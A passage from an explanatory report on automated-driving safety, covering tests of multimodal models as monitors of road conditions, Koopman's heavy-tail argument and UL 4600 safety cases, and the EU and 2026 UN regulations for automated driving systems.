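The instructions made a large difference. With a plain list of the concepts, GPT-4o named 40% correctly. It reached 73% in the same experiment when the researchers divided the list among five "experts", such as one for weather and one for signs, and told each to reason step by step. Asking the model to check its first answers lowered the score to 36%. The best method required more than 24,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of instructions per picture, plus five passes over the picture.

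A monitor must also avoid false alarms, which the first test did not measure. On a second collection of street scenes, with fewer and more ordinary categories, Gemini found 98% of the items, but 29% of its detections were wrong. GPT-4o found 92% of the items, and 18% of its detections were wrong. A false alarm could make a car stop or hand over control for no reason, which is dangerous in dense traffic.

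Ünal and colleagues conclude that 73% is too low for a car to rely on, but that the models could already help offline, for example by auditing a route before cars use it, with people checking for mistakes. The models might well do worse on the road, since the researchers picked pictures that showed each concept clearly, mostly in daylight. But all four models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

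Better models would help most with conditions that are visible in camera images but that nobody measures, such as faded lane lines. They would not solve the problem of a pedestrian in a dark coat. If the pedestrian barely shows up in the camera image, a model using the same image has little more information than the car's own detector.

### Koopman and the incomplete list

Koopman objects to treating a list of factors as proof that nothing is missing, but not to lists themselves. In 2019 he and Frank Fratrik drew up a long list of factors for describing where automated vehicles operate, which Shakeri calls comprehensive. Heyn and colleagues cite their paper on the difficulty of capturing every scenario.

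A list falls short partly because roads change. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which developers had not foreseen and many training datasets lack. A detector would generally label the rider a pedestrian, although a scooter moves much faster than someone on foot.

Koopman's other reason is what he calls the heavy tail, meaning that a large share of the danger may come from a huge number of different events, each very rare. Suppose two fleets each meet a dangerous surprise once every 100,000 miles on average:

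- The first faces 10 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per million miles. After 10 million miles it has almost certainly met all of them, and its engineers can fix every one.
- The second faces 10,000 kinds, each occurring once per billion miles. After 10 million miles it has also had about 100 surprises, but nearly all of different kinds. Fixing all of them removes only about 1% of the danger.

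Nobody knows which fleet real traffic resembles more. Crashes involving towed pickups, articulated buses and a pedestrian thrown into the lane by another car suggest that many different rare factors cause crashes, but a handful of notable cases cannot show how many.

Koopman's answer is largely in UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products that Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. He was its principal author. The standard requires developers to write a safety case, the structured argument that Koopman found missing from Uber's documents, and keep it up to date. It gives many prompts for what the argument should consider, including the ODD, but sets no pass mark and prescribes no road test.

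The safety case also needs safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show one of its claims to be false. For example, a developer might claim that the car detects stopped vehicles early enough to brake for them. The matching indicator would count how often the car first detected a stopped vehicle when it was already within stopping distance. If the count exceeds a limit set beforehand, the claim is wrong and the developer has to find out why, even if nobody has been hurt. The count would include late detections with causes the developer had not anticipated, such as flashing lights or an odd-shaped trailer.

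ISO 21448 also includes part of this approach. It requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable and to monitor vehicles in service for new risks, so it differs from Koopman's approach mostly in emphasis.

Learning from the field requires something to go wrong first, an objection the NTSB raised when NHTSA declined to verify ODD limits. This is less of a problem when developers learn from harmless events, but such warnings do not guarantee a quick repair. Waymo's collisions with chains and gates went on for two years.

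A more serious difficulty is that a car's measurements of itself depend on what it perceives. An October 2026 paper by the European Commission, also in the GlobalAutoRegs index, tested how well two indicators distinguished crashes from normal driving, using driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832.

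These are good results for known distances. But in the Philadelphia crash, the Ford's combined sensors registered nothing ahead for about a second as the car approached the stopped Elantra. An indicator using that output would have shown a clear road. Tesla's degradation detection, which is supposed to detect when the cameras cannot see, also depends on the system it monitors.

Engineers can get around part of this by working backwards from detection failures. The Ford detected the Elantra, but far too late to stop. If the Elantra had been just off the road, the same late detection could have appeared in the log of an uneventful drive. Objects that the car never detects don't appear in the log, so developers need another source to find them, such as a different kind of sensor or people reviewing video. For perception factors, working backwards is more promising than a longer ODD because it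 can reveal a weakness before anyone has named its cause. But it depends on the developer looking for these failures and on someone outside the company being able to check.

### What the European rules require

EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles, so it does not cover Level 2 systems such as Autopilot. According to the European Commission's non-binding guide to the regulation, edited by Ciuffo and colleagues, an automated driving system must operate safely within its operational design domain (ODD), run only there, and be able to monitor whether it is inside. The guide recommends describing the ODD with an appropriate taxonomy, such as PAS 1883 or ISO 34503, but a manufacturer may use something else.

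The regulation covers perception factors mainly through test scenarios. Manufacturers must go beyond a minimum set and generate scenarios that cover "reasonably foreseeable critical situations" within the ODD, and document how they did it. A road worker in reflective clothing at night is surely foreseeable, so a manufacturer could not ignore that situation just because PAS 1883 has no entry for clothing. However, the guide allows a manufacturer to consider a situation without testing it if the risk analysis supports this.

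Manufacturers must also notify the authorities without delay of crashes that cause injuries needing medical help, serious damage or an airbag deployment. They have a month to report occurrences that they need to remedy, and must submit a wider report every year. One possible safety target suggested in the regulation is no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 30 mph, that is one death per 300 million miles, so a small fleet would have to drive for far too long before deaths alone could show whether it met the target.

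### The UN's rules and their status

In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulations approved common rules for automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as the first global ones. The forum held two votes because countries belong to two different agreements. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement voted, all in favour. Under that agreement, a vehicle produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks.

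The version for those countries, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet law. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027.

The United States, Canada and China belong to the other agreement, from 1998, under which the rules are Global Technical Regulation No. 26. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country then begins its own process for adopting all or part of such a regulation, and may decline if it gives its reasons. NHTSA has also begun updating its voluntary guidance. Its proposed topics include work zones, emergency responders and safety cases, but none is specifically about describing an ODD.

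Both UN texts are closer to Koopman's approach than to a longer list of attributes. The global version, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after deployment, and testing in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. The ODD is part of the safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* defines the ODD as the conditions under which a feature "is designed to operate", a definition that neither includes nor excludes perception factors.

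One proposed change in the draft guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, allows for limits that depend on one another's values. This would suit fog, where the safe speed depends on visibility. Under another passage, the ODD may not need to change when a system moves into a new area whose conditions fall within the existing bounds. However, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the manufacturer would have to amend the safety case if people there drive or walk in ways the system has not already been shown to handle.

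The UN forum is due to vote on the guidance in March 2027. Topics for a second phase of work include end-to-end AI and how to describe an ODD. The group responsible holds its first meeting in The Hague on December 7, 2026, and has until January 2029 to propose changes.
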